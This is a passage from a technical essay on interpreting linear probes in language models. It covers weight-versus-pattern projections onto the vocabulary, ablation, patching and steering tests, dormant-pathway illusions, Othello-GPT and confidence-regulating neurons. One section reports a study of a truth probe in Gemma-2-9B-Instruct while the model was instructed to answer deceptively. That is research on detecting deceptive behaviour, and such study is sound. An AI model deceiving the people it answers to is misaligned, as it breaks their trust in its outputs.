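A rough calculation shows how this could affect a token list. LLaMA 3.1 8B has 4,096-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If the rest of the weight vector pointed in a random direction, the best-matching token would have a cosine of about 0.07 with it. To outrank that token in the raw projection, a concept token would need a cosine of roughly 0.22 with the pattern. In a projection of the pattern itself, about 0.07 would be enough. Real unembedding vectors aren't spread evenly in all directions, so these numbers are only approximate, but a concept token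 could plausibly be lost in the raw list and visible in the corrected one.

Mehrafarin and Konstas didn't project any of their vectors onto the vocabulary, and Nikankin and colleagues report projections only of raw weights, so it is unknown whether the importance probes have readable patterns. This would be easy to check, because their code and data are public. One could take the average activation on important steps minus the average on removable steps at each layer, and project the difference. That projection ignores the normalisation, so it would be better to apply the full logit lens to every step and calculate each token's covariance with the probe's score. This method also works for a non-linear probe.

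### The causal inner product

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch derived a related correction from the model's output in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They start from a more general form of the freedom to change units. A model's predictions depend on the dot products u_t·h. If we multiplied every final activation by an invertible matrix and every unembedding vector by that matrix's inverse transpose, the predictions would stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors could change. We therefore need a reason to prefer one way of measuring angles over another.

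Their reason is that concepts which can vary freely of each other should be at right angles. A word's language and its gender are an example, since one can change "king" to "queen" or to the French "roi" without having to change the other property. They call a way of measuring angles that respects this a causal inner product. They estimate one from G, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary:

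⟨u, v⟩ = u^T G^-1 v

This inner product also converts reading vectors into writing vectors. The row for "queen" minus the row for "king" is a reading vector, because its dot product with the final activation is the difference between the two logits. Multiplying it by G^-1 gives the matching writing vector. Adding that writing vector to the activation should favour "queen" over "king" without making the model switch to French.

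Both methods multiply the probe's reading vector by a matrix before any projection to tokens. Haufe's group uses the covariance of the activations, while Park, Choe and Veitch use the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. The results are sure to agree only if these two matrices are proportional, and nothing guarantees that. Which one to use depends on the purpose. The activation covariance comes from a particular set of texts, and the resulting vector describes what varies with the probe's score on them. The inverse unembedding covariance comes from the model's weights alone, and the resulting vector is meant to change one concept while leaving independent ones as they are.

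For a probe on a middle layer, the activation covariance is the safer choice because it comes from the same layer. Park, Choe and Veitch's argument is about the final activation, just before the model applies W_U. Using G at an earlier layer assumes that layer has the same coordinates as the last one.

### Regularisation and near-ties

Researchers rarely use the exact solution S^-1 d. They usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to stop the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. With the most common penalty the solution becomes, up to scale,

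w = (S + λI)^-1 d

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-entry example, the penalty has the following effects on the probe and on the raw projections:

| Penalty λ | Weights | Accuracy | Concept token | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5.26, −4.74) | 87.4% | 5.26 | 5.68 |
| 0.1 | (2.75, −2.25) | 87.0% | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| 1 | (0.63, −0.28) | 78.8% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
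| Very large | along (1, 0) | 69.1% | positive | 0 |

A small penalty lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point and returns the concept token to the top of the list. Two researchers could therefore train equally good probes on the same data but publish different token lists because they chose different penalties.

As the penalty grows, the weight vector turns towards the mean difference, so the raw projection improves while the probe gets worse. The pattern also becomes less reliable. With a very large penalty, the probe scores texts by the first entry alone. The second entry varies with the first, so the pattern also includes it and becomes (1.25, 0.9). The unrelated token then scores −1.08 and looks as if the concept suppresses it. The pattern still correctly describes what varies with this probe's score, but the score now contains noise that a better probe would have removed.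 For the same reason, someone who already has a mean-difference vector should project it unchanged, since multiplying it by the covariance would introduce the error that the correction is supposed to remove.

The near-perfect match between patterns and mean differences in LLaMA and Qwen suggests that ordinary penalties don't cause much trouble of this kind. Still, the neuroscience paper *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* warns that the signs of patterns can depend on regularisation and on correlations between sources, and uses only their absolute values. Absolute values wouldn't suit a vocabulary projection, because the sign determines whether a direction promotes or suppresses a token.

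Even with a fixed penalty, many different weight vectors can be about equally accurate. The linear importance probe for the smallest DeepSeek model has more than 40,000 weights, one for each activation entry at each layer. On MATH-500 that model had 114 usable chains of reasoning, which probably supplied only two or three thousand labelled steps. With far fewer examples than weights, many directions are at right angles to every activation in the training set. Adding any of them to the weight vector leaves the training scores unchanged but can change the token list completely. Regularisation favours some of these weight vectors over others, but not because they are closer to anything the model computes.

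Mehrafarin and Konstas measured a milder version of this instability. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. For each probe, they compared the two least similar weight vectors. The median cosine for these pairs was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, whereas for patterns and mean differences it was 0.99. Leaving out different questions therefore changed the estimates of how the classes differ only slightly, but it changed the weights used to tell the classes apart more.

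Mean differences aren't unique either, because they depend on the texts being averaged. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, different prompt types produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. Weight vectors that give a probe the same accuracy form such a class, and the raw projection depends on which of them training produced. Before interpreting the projected tokens, a researcher should at least retrain the probe on different samples and check whether the same tokens appear.

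### What the pattern doesn't repair

Noise cancellation can't explain every unreadable direction. Nadaf's function vectors also had incoherent projections, even though they were differences between averages and had no noise-cancelling weights to correct.

One possible cause is that a middle layer stores the same information along different directions from the final layer, which W_U is suited to. Projecting either the weights or the pattern from that middle layer would then give the wrong tokens. The covariance formula would still hold, but the lens scores in it would no longer measure which tokens the model is likely to output.

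Another reason is that the concept may have no matching token. A model that has processed a positive review has some reason to produce words like "great", so a sentiment direction might well raise their scores. If a probe instead detects that the current step of a proof is important, it is less clear which word should become more likely. Later layers could use such a property to decide what to attend to without making any particular word more probable. The pattern would then project to tokens as meaningless as those from the weights, even if it described the property perfectly.

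A readable pattern can also mislead, because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the positive reviews in the training data were mostly of comedies, the mean difference would reflect comedy as well as praise, and "funny" might rank above "great". For the importance probes, a list full of digits and equals signs could just mean that important steps contain more calculation. The measured surface features, including counts of numbers and arithmetic symbols, correlated only weakly with the probe's predictions, but a weak correlation over thousands of steps may still put those tokens at the top of a list.

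## Does an accurate probe show that the model uses the direction?

Even a perfect description of how activations vary with a property would not show whether the model uses that variation. An accurate probe might be responding to something that usually accompanies the property, or it might have learned the task from its training labels while relying little on the model's representations. The property might also be present in the activations without any later layer using it.

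Joshi and colleagues sort such questions with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal claims. The lowest rung covers whether A goes together with B, the second whether changing A changes B, and the third whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one rung isn't enough to settle a question on a higher one. A probe that predicts when a chat model will refuse a request gives evidence on the lowest rung. It shows that refusal can be decoded from the activations at the probed layer, but another concept in an earlier layer could be affecting both those activations and the refusal.

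### What did the probe learn?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

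| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was no better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising. But the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, so a simple probe can memorise a lot too. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

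That explanation points to a weakness in the control. If the activations identify the word, a probe can use them to look up the word's random tag, so a high score on the control task isn't due to the probe alone. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a method that uses prompts to obtain the labels. The method's accuracy on random tags was 74.5%, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. Selectivity therefore seems to measure how much easier the real task is than memorising words, and it doesn't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

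The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. One answer is to build the control around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning will help the model answer immediately. Activations from early in the chain help more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position. At the layers they concentrate on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in LLaMA and 0.26 in Qwen, so the real probes detect something besides position.

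Nikankin and colleagues' random-label control for the importance probes is less informative. If every reasoning step gets its own random label, the training labels don't help predict the held-out ones, so even a probe that had memorised its entire training set would score 50% on held-out steps. Shuffling the labels among steps at the same position would be a harder test.

### Removing a property from BERT

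No control of this kind can show that the model uses what the probe found. Belinkov describes a study in which he, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property couldn't help with the task, but probes could learn to predict it from the models' activations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property in *Amnesic Probing* by removing it from the activations that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer and checking whether BERT still predicted words correctly. For each property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted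 about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
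| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT depends on something in the part-of-speech directions, since removing them did much more damage than removing random ones. Probes could also find phrase boundaries, but removing those directions did no harm. The large drop for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. This version of BERT has 768 entries per activation, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

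The finding about phrase boundaries also has limits. The researchers removed the boundary information after BERT's last layer, and they suggest that BERT may have finished using it by then. In the experiments above, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So BERT may use the boundaries a little.

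Elazar and colleagues report that a probe's accuracy had no correlation with the importance of the property. That conclusion rests on six properties, and it compares raw accuracies even though always guessing the most common named-entity label would score 86%. If we subtract the score of the most common label from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77. With six data points, that isn't statistically significant either, and the number of directions removed also varies. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that models' predictions were more consistent with properties that were easier to extract. A model may well be more likely to use a property that a probe can decode, but a researcher can't infer in any single case that it does.

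### Truth in a chat model and counting in a vision model

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for factual truth in Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model true and false statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activation at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

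Despite the paper's title, this direction affects the output. When the researchers removed it, the model changed its answer on 18.1% of statements. They mainly wanted to know which SAE latents carry that effect. They ranked 16,384 latents by the dot product of the probe's weights with each latent's writing vector, and separately by how strongly a small change in the latent's activity would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 in each ranking shared only 12 latents, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

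The researchers then removed latents in sets of 16:

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents best aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the latents high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. Another comparison was between the latents high in both rankings and an equal number that ranked high only for the probe. Removing those high in both changed up to 27% of answers, while removing the others changed about 6%. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% in a fairer test, when the latents were chosen using half of the statements and tested on the other half.

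The most informative set, in the top row, was selected by both how active each latent was on real statements and how well it aligned with the probe. It shared only three latents with the set chosen by alignment alone and changed nearly three times as many answers. Ranking latents by their dot product with the raw weights has the same flaw as ranking tokens that way, because neither ranking depends on the activations.

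In one run with 800 statements, setting these latents to zero changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. Even so, 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Setting the latents to zero seems to push the model towards "False" whatever the statement, so the experiment is stronger evidence that they influence the answer than that the model uses them to tell true from false. It also covers just one model and one layer.

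Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer and found that information a probe can decode does not always affect the model's answer, and that information affecting the answer is not always decodable. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the others, and the model bases its answer on CLS. They trained a 12-layer model on images of one to ten black shapes until it counted perfectly.

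Suppose one image contains shapes A and B and a second contains only A. Patching A's activation from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2 in the middle layers, even though A is in both images. Linear probes trained on object tokens at those layers couldn't determine the count accurately. In the last layers they could, with over 90% accuracy, but patching the same tokens no longer had any effect. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

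The architecture largely explains why some tokens had no effect even though probes could read them. After the last attention block, nothing can move from an object token to CLS, so the information in the object tokens can no longer affect the answer. Similarly, in a language model, an activation after the last attention block can affect only the prediction at its own position. For the CLS token in the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the object tokens, which would dilute a patch made too early. They call this account preliminary. A researcher who relied on a probe would have made the opposite mistake with the middle-layer object tokens, dismissing activations that the model was using. Their influence was imprecise for larger counts, however. Patching in one shape from an image of three raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3.

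### Ablating or steering along a single direction

These experiments removed many directions or replaced whole activations. To test a single probe direction, a researcher has to change the activation along some vector. The obvious choice is the probe's weight vector w, which reads from the activation but may be a poor choice for writing to it.

In the two-entry example from the previous section, the classes differ by d = (1, 0) and the best weights are w = (5.26, −4.74). Ordinary ablation along w makes the probe's score zero for every activation, but the class averages still differ by (0.45, 0.50), and a new probe could reach 60% accuracy. A later layer that reads only the first entry would still receive some of the information. So even if the ablation hardly changed the model's behaviour, the model might still use the property.

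A better ablation measures with w and subtracts along d:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·d) d

If the activations average zero, this replaces the first entry with 0.9 times the second, the best estimate of the first entry that doesn't use the class. No linear probe can then do better than guessing. For a real probe, the pattern takes the place of d, both here and in steering. Since a real probe's weights and pattern can point in very different directions, the choice between them could easily determine the result.

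Setting a score to zero doesn't necessarily remove the information either. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MW and JB describe linear probes for the first letter of a token, one per letter, trained on the input embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Choosing the probe whose weight vector is closest in direction to the embedding gives the right letter for 98.7% of tokens. GPT-J is right for 96.7% when prompted for the first letter.

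MW and JB removed the direction for the correct letter from over 1,000 embeddings, and GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of them. The model may still use these directions, because for most tokens the correct letter is the only one of the 26 with a positive similarity, and zero is still higher than the other 25 values, which are negative. When MW and JB subtracted twice as much, so that the similarity became negative, GPT-J got 25% of the letters wrong, usually naming another letter of the same word. When they added the vector for a different letter, GPT-J named that letter in 94% of 300 trials, or 98% after they corrected for the different lengths of the probe vectors.

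They also checked whether GPT-J could still define the words. With a moderate subtraction, it gave the first letter of "hatred" as "a" but still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike. Doubling the strength of the added vectors changed the letter almost every time, but it also made some definitions wrong, and GPT-J defined "bare" as "to make a hole in the ground". Large moves in random directions produced the same odd definitions. A strong enough push along any direction changes what a model does, so a researcher has to show that the change is specific. GPT-J probably has other ways to find the first letter, because it kept giving correct answers long after the similarities pointed to the wrong letter.

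Such redundancy is a common reason for null results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions two forms. The model may represent the property in more than one place, or backup components that are normally inactive may take over when someone interferes. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 22 directions before linear probes could no longer find the ends of phrases, which suggests that the first form can be widespread. An experiment that removes one direction will therefore often leave the property nearly intact.

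### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching along a direction avoids the problem of choosing a strength. Take two texts A and B that differ in the property, and let v be a direction of length 1. The researcher replaces B's score along v with A's:

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Makelov and colleagues show that patching along v can make the model treat text B like text A even if the model doesn't store the property along v. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for text A and −1 for text B, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is 0 for both texts, but later layers would respond strongly if it changed. The model therefore uses neither entry to distinguish the texts. Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces text B's component along v with text A's, which changes B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Later layers respond to the change in the second entry, so the output changes.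 The patch has used the difference in the first entry to change the second, which the model never does on its own. The researchers call a direction like the second entry dormant and the result an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found real cases of the illusion with distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradient descent to find the direction with the largest effect when patched. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the method found a direction inside an MLP block that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP blocks are especially vulnerable because their hidden layer is usually about four times as wide as the residual stream. At least three quarters of the hidden dimensions therefore have no effect on the block's output,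 which leaves many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. They also describe a successful case, in which further experiments on the mechanism confirmed the role of a single direction for the same position information.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated its directions. Part of this dispute is about what counts as representing something. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, on another view of their cases, the block does contain the variable twice, along two directions whose effects normally cancel. They find it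 implausible that nearly every such block would work like this. The answer seems clearer for a functional feature, because later computation has to depend on the direction's value when the model runs normally, and a pathway that becomes active only during an experiment doesn't meet that condition.

The noise-cancelling weights in a probe direction could cause a similar problem, even though probe directions usually belong to the residual stream and nobody trains them to maximise a causal effect. In our two-entry example, patching along w from the average positive text into the average negative one changes the activation by (0.55, −0.50). The second entry changes although the classes don't differ in it. If later layers responded only to that entry, the patch would change the output, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the change to the property. Splitting the direction into parts would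 reveal the mistake, because patching the second entry alone would do nothing on average.

### How reliable is steering?

Steering can be unreliable even with a suitable writing vector. Braun computed steering vectors as differences between average activations and tested them on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors shifted Llama 2-7B-Chat towards the intended answers on average, but they made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

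Each training example gives a difference between two activations, one for each answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun found that steering worked better when the differences pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. Vectors made from different types of prompt also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single line in the activations. If that is right, a steering failure may be better evidence about the shape of the representation than about whether the model uses it.

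The thesis also reports that, on the least steerable datasets, the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering vector, but a trained linear classifier separated them almost completely. This suggests that some behaviours are decodable but hard to steer. However, Braun tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations used to train it, and each has 4,096 entries, so held-out activations would be needed to confirm that the behaviours are decodable.

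### What would establish a functional feature?

No single experiment excludes all these errors, but several together could make a good case that a probe has found a functional feature:

1. The probe predicts the property on held-out texts. It clearly beats control probes that can use only the likely shortcuts, such as position, length or the identity of the word.
2. Removing the property makes the relevant behaviour worse in the expected way. The researcher subtracts along the pattern and moves the score to its average instead of to zero. Random changes of the same size do much less, and unrelated abilities survive.
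3. Patching the score from one text into another moves the output towards that of the first text. The part of the direction that has the effect also differs between the two texts when nobody intervenes, which rules out a dormant pathway.
4. Steering in both directions has opposite effects on new texts, at strengths close to the model's normal range. The researcher reports how many texts moved the wrong way as well as the average.

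The case would be stronger if the researcher also found the attention heads or neurons that read the direction, as Makelov and colleagues did in their successful example. Ablation is the test most likely to fail for a real feature, because the model may store the same information in more than one place. If patching and steering work but ablation doesn't, the model probably has another copy. If all three fail along the raw weights, the researcher should repeat them along the pattern before concluding anything. Even if every test succeeds, the results would support a claim only about the kinds of text tested, and Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that one has found *the* mechanism for a behaviour.

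By this standard, the evidence for the importance probes includes part of the first result and none of the others. There is more evidence for Gemma's truth direction, since removing it changes the model's answers far more often than removing random latents does. But the evidence that the model uses it to distinguish true statements from false ones is incomplete. A researcher could obtain all four results without projecting the direction onto the vocabulary.

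## Must a direction that the model uses correspond to a token?

Perhaps any direction that passes the causal tests for a functional feature must also have a readable projection. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so anything it computes must eventually change the scores of some tokens or have no effect on its behaviour. If this meant that every useful direction had to align with tokens, a probe direction that projects to nonsense would be suspect, however accurate the probe was.

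Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) come closest to turning this intuition into a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They argue that a transformer's architecture forces it to represent meaningful properties along fixed directions, and that the tokens supply those directions.

### The argument from linear readouts

Saurez and colleagues start from the fact that parts of a transformer communicate through linear maps, such as W_U and the matrix W_OV in each attention head.

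They call a property communicable if it takes the same value in at least two different contexts and some fixed weighting of the logits recovers that value. If the vector φ holds one weight per vocabulary token, the second condition is

φ^T W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here h(c) is the activation in context c, f(c) is the value of the property, and g turns that value into a number. In their example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" both express France.

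To prove this, let w = W_U^T φ, so that the condition becomes w·h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts have the same value of the property, their activations must have the same dot product with w, so the activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. We can therefore split each activation into a part that carries the property and a remainder perpendicular to w. The parts that carry the property span a subspace that depends on the property and the readout, but not on the particular text. This result is the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem, and the same proof works with W_OV in place of W_U. For a property with only two values, Saurez and colleagues argue that the subspace is a single line.

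To test the role of the linear readout, researchers trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the usual unembedding matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. So a model with a nonlinear readout can keep its answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. A model with an ordinary unembedding matrix can't do this at the last layer.

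Another of their arguments links directions to tokens more closely. W_U has far more rows than an activation has entries, so the rows can't all be at right angles to each other. Saurez and colleagues argue that the most efficient solution is to build each row from a smaller set of shared directions. For example, the rows for "dog" and "cat" might both contain a mammal direction. Projecting that direction would then put the names of mammals near the top of the list. An unreadable projection would suggest that a direction isn't one of the shared ones.

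### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is much weaker than it may sound, because its conclusion is close to its assumption. It assumes that a fixed dot product recovers the property and concludes that the property lies along the fixed line through w. It doesn't imply that w resembles any row of W_U, because φ can give any weight to any token, so w can be any mixture of rows. In a model with about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 entries per activation, the rows almost certainly span the whole space, which makes every possible direction a mixture of them. A mixture that gives tiny weights to thousands of unrelated tokens satisfies the definition just as well as one that gives large weights to "great" and "wonderful".

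A direction that an attention head uses also need not correspond to a token. When a head reads a property, φ weights the entries of the head's output and doesn't involve the vocabulary. Saurez and colleagues also point out that a head changes the direction it transmits from d to W_OV d, so a direction that doesn't align with tokens could do so after a head copies it to another position.

The mammal argument depends on W_U and applies best to properties that help the model choose between next tokens. It also compares how efficient different representations are, but training isn't guaranteed to find the most efficient one. The model could also use a property only to determine where an attention head attends, a kind of routing that Saurez and colleagues exclude from their claims.

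Their Self-Reference Property is about a token's activation, not its row in W_U. Under this property, running "France" through the model produces an activation that points along the direction that represents France in every other context. The proof assumes that the activation contains little besides the property being represented. That is doubtful, since the activation for "France" must also reflect that it is a country and a noun, and the researchers themselves subtract the average over all the country tokens before using these directions to classify texts. The proof also includes a step from a reading vector, w, to a writing vector, the token's activation. In the probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas measured, the corresponding vectors were more than 70 degrees apart.

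In LLaMA3-8B, Saurez and colleagues compared each attention head's output on a class token, such as "France", with its average output on phrases that describe the class without naming it. In 86% to 98% of heads, depending on the dataset, the output on the token was more similar to the average for its own class than to those for other classes. A head counts however small the difference is, so this doesn't establish that the vectors are nearly parallel.

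They also used the token directions as classifiers without any further training. The best head in LLaMA3-8B picked the right country out of five 83% of the time, and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. These figures may be somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many heads. In GPT-2 Small, the method identified languages well (88%), but scored only 25% on six classes of animal and 17% on emotions, where guessing would score about 17% on either task. Saurez and colleagues describe the performance across models as consistent, which seems generous. The small model's text output often failed to identify the classes too, so part of the problem may be that the model never learned them.

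A token's activation can often supply a useful direction for the thing the token names, but many properties have no token that names them. For example, a model that reads "the actor will see the chef" has to distinguish it from "the chef will see the actor", which contains the same words. There are tokens for "actor" and "chef", or for pieces of them, but none for "actor as the subject".

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* gives a small-scale example of a model depending on this kind of information. The researchers trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six items drawn from 20, which gives 120 combinations of item and position but only 20 item tokens. When they replaced a network's internal state with a reconstruction built from item-position pairs, the network still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. These networks aren't transformers,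 but like transformers they have to represent more things than they have tokens for.

### Board squares in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model has eight layers, 512 entries per activation and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its input is only a list of moves, without the state of the board.

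The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), recovered the state of the board from the activations with nonlinear probes but had poor results with linear ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the labels caused the poor linear results. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty reached about 75% accuracy, compared with about 62% for always choosing the most common state. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99.6%.

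To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues edited the residual stream by adding the direction that corresponded to a changed board. They took the model's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the changed board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

| Intended change | Average errors without the intervention | Average errors with it |
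|---|---|---|
| Change who owns a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo the capture of a disc on the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| Change the board after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

With the intervention, the model predicted moves almost as if the board had changed. Its predictions changed in specific ways and followed the rules of the game, so general disruption can't explain the result. The researchers had to intervene at several layers to get this effect, possibly because later layers could still use information written earlier.

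A direction's effect on the moves depends heavily on later computation. Suppose I have a disc on E3, you have one on D3, and C3 is empty. I can play at C3, because my discs would trap yours. If the disc on D3 were mine, that line would not make C3 a legal move. Which moves are legal depends on the surrounding squares, so the direction for "D3 is yours" can't promote a fixed set of them.

A projection onto the 60 tokens would probably show a weak preference for squares near D3, or no clear pattern. It couldn't show "D3 is yours", because no token has that meaning. Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix and their probes to activations from the same layers, and got candidate moves from the matrix and the board state from the probes.

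Some directions in the model are more closely related to tokens. The direction for "A4 is empty" has a natural link to the token A4, since a player can move only to an empty square. Nanda and colleagues passed each move's embedding through the first layer's attention heads to get a direction for "played", which pointed nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. This connects the "empty" direction to the embedding matrix, but projecting it onto W_U wouldn't necessarily reveal the connection.

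Othello-GPT shows that a transformer can use directions with no corresponding token, but its small vocabulary makes this unusually easy. The 60 rows of W_U span at most 60 of the model's 512 dimensions, so at least 452 independent directions have no direct effect on any logit, ignoring normalisation. A large language model has more tokens than dimensions, so there may be no direction that its W_U maps to zero.

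### Controlling confidence without choosing a token

A large model can still have directions that W_U maps almost to zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that write along such directions and, through the final normalisation, control how confident the model is in its next token.

Let n be a direction for which W_U n is close to zero. A neuron that adds a large multiple of n to the final vector barely changes the logits directly, but it makes the vector longer. The normalisation before W_U then shrinks the rest of the vector, including the parts that determine the logits.

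For example, suppose the final vector has length 10 and gives two tokens logits of 6 and 3, while every other token has negligible probability. The model assigns about 95% probability to the first token. A neuron then adds a component of length 17.3 along n, at right angles to the original vector. The total length becomes about 20, so normalisation halves the logits to 3 and 1.5. The first token's probability falls to 82%, although it is still the most likely token.

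The effect passes through the final normalisation, so it doesn't require any later attention or MLP block. A vocabulary projection leaves this step out, so every token gets a score close to zero and the ten highest-scoring tokens are meaningless. Researchers could avoid being misled by reporting the size of the scores and comparing them with those of other directions of the same length. They could also change the neuron's output while holding the normalisation's scale factor fixed. If the effect on confidence disappears, the neuron was acting through the scale factor.

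A direction like this has a clear function and a meaning people can state, but no particular token corresponds to it. A probe for the model's confidence might well find such a direction.

### Counting characters to break a line

A model may also use a property without using the direction of the token that names it. When a language model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to track roughly how many characters are on the current line to break it in the right place. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) studies the representations behind this ability.

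Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adapted the task to test whether the model uses directions associated with number tokens. They used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which maps a layer's activation to the final layer using its average first-order effect there, then applies the logit lens. This gives one vector per vocabulary token at each layer. They could swap two concepts by exchanging an activation's components along the two concepts' J-lens vectors and leaving the rest unchanged.

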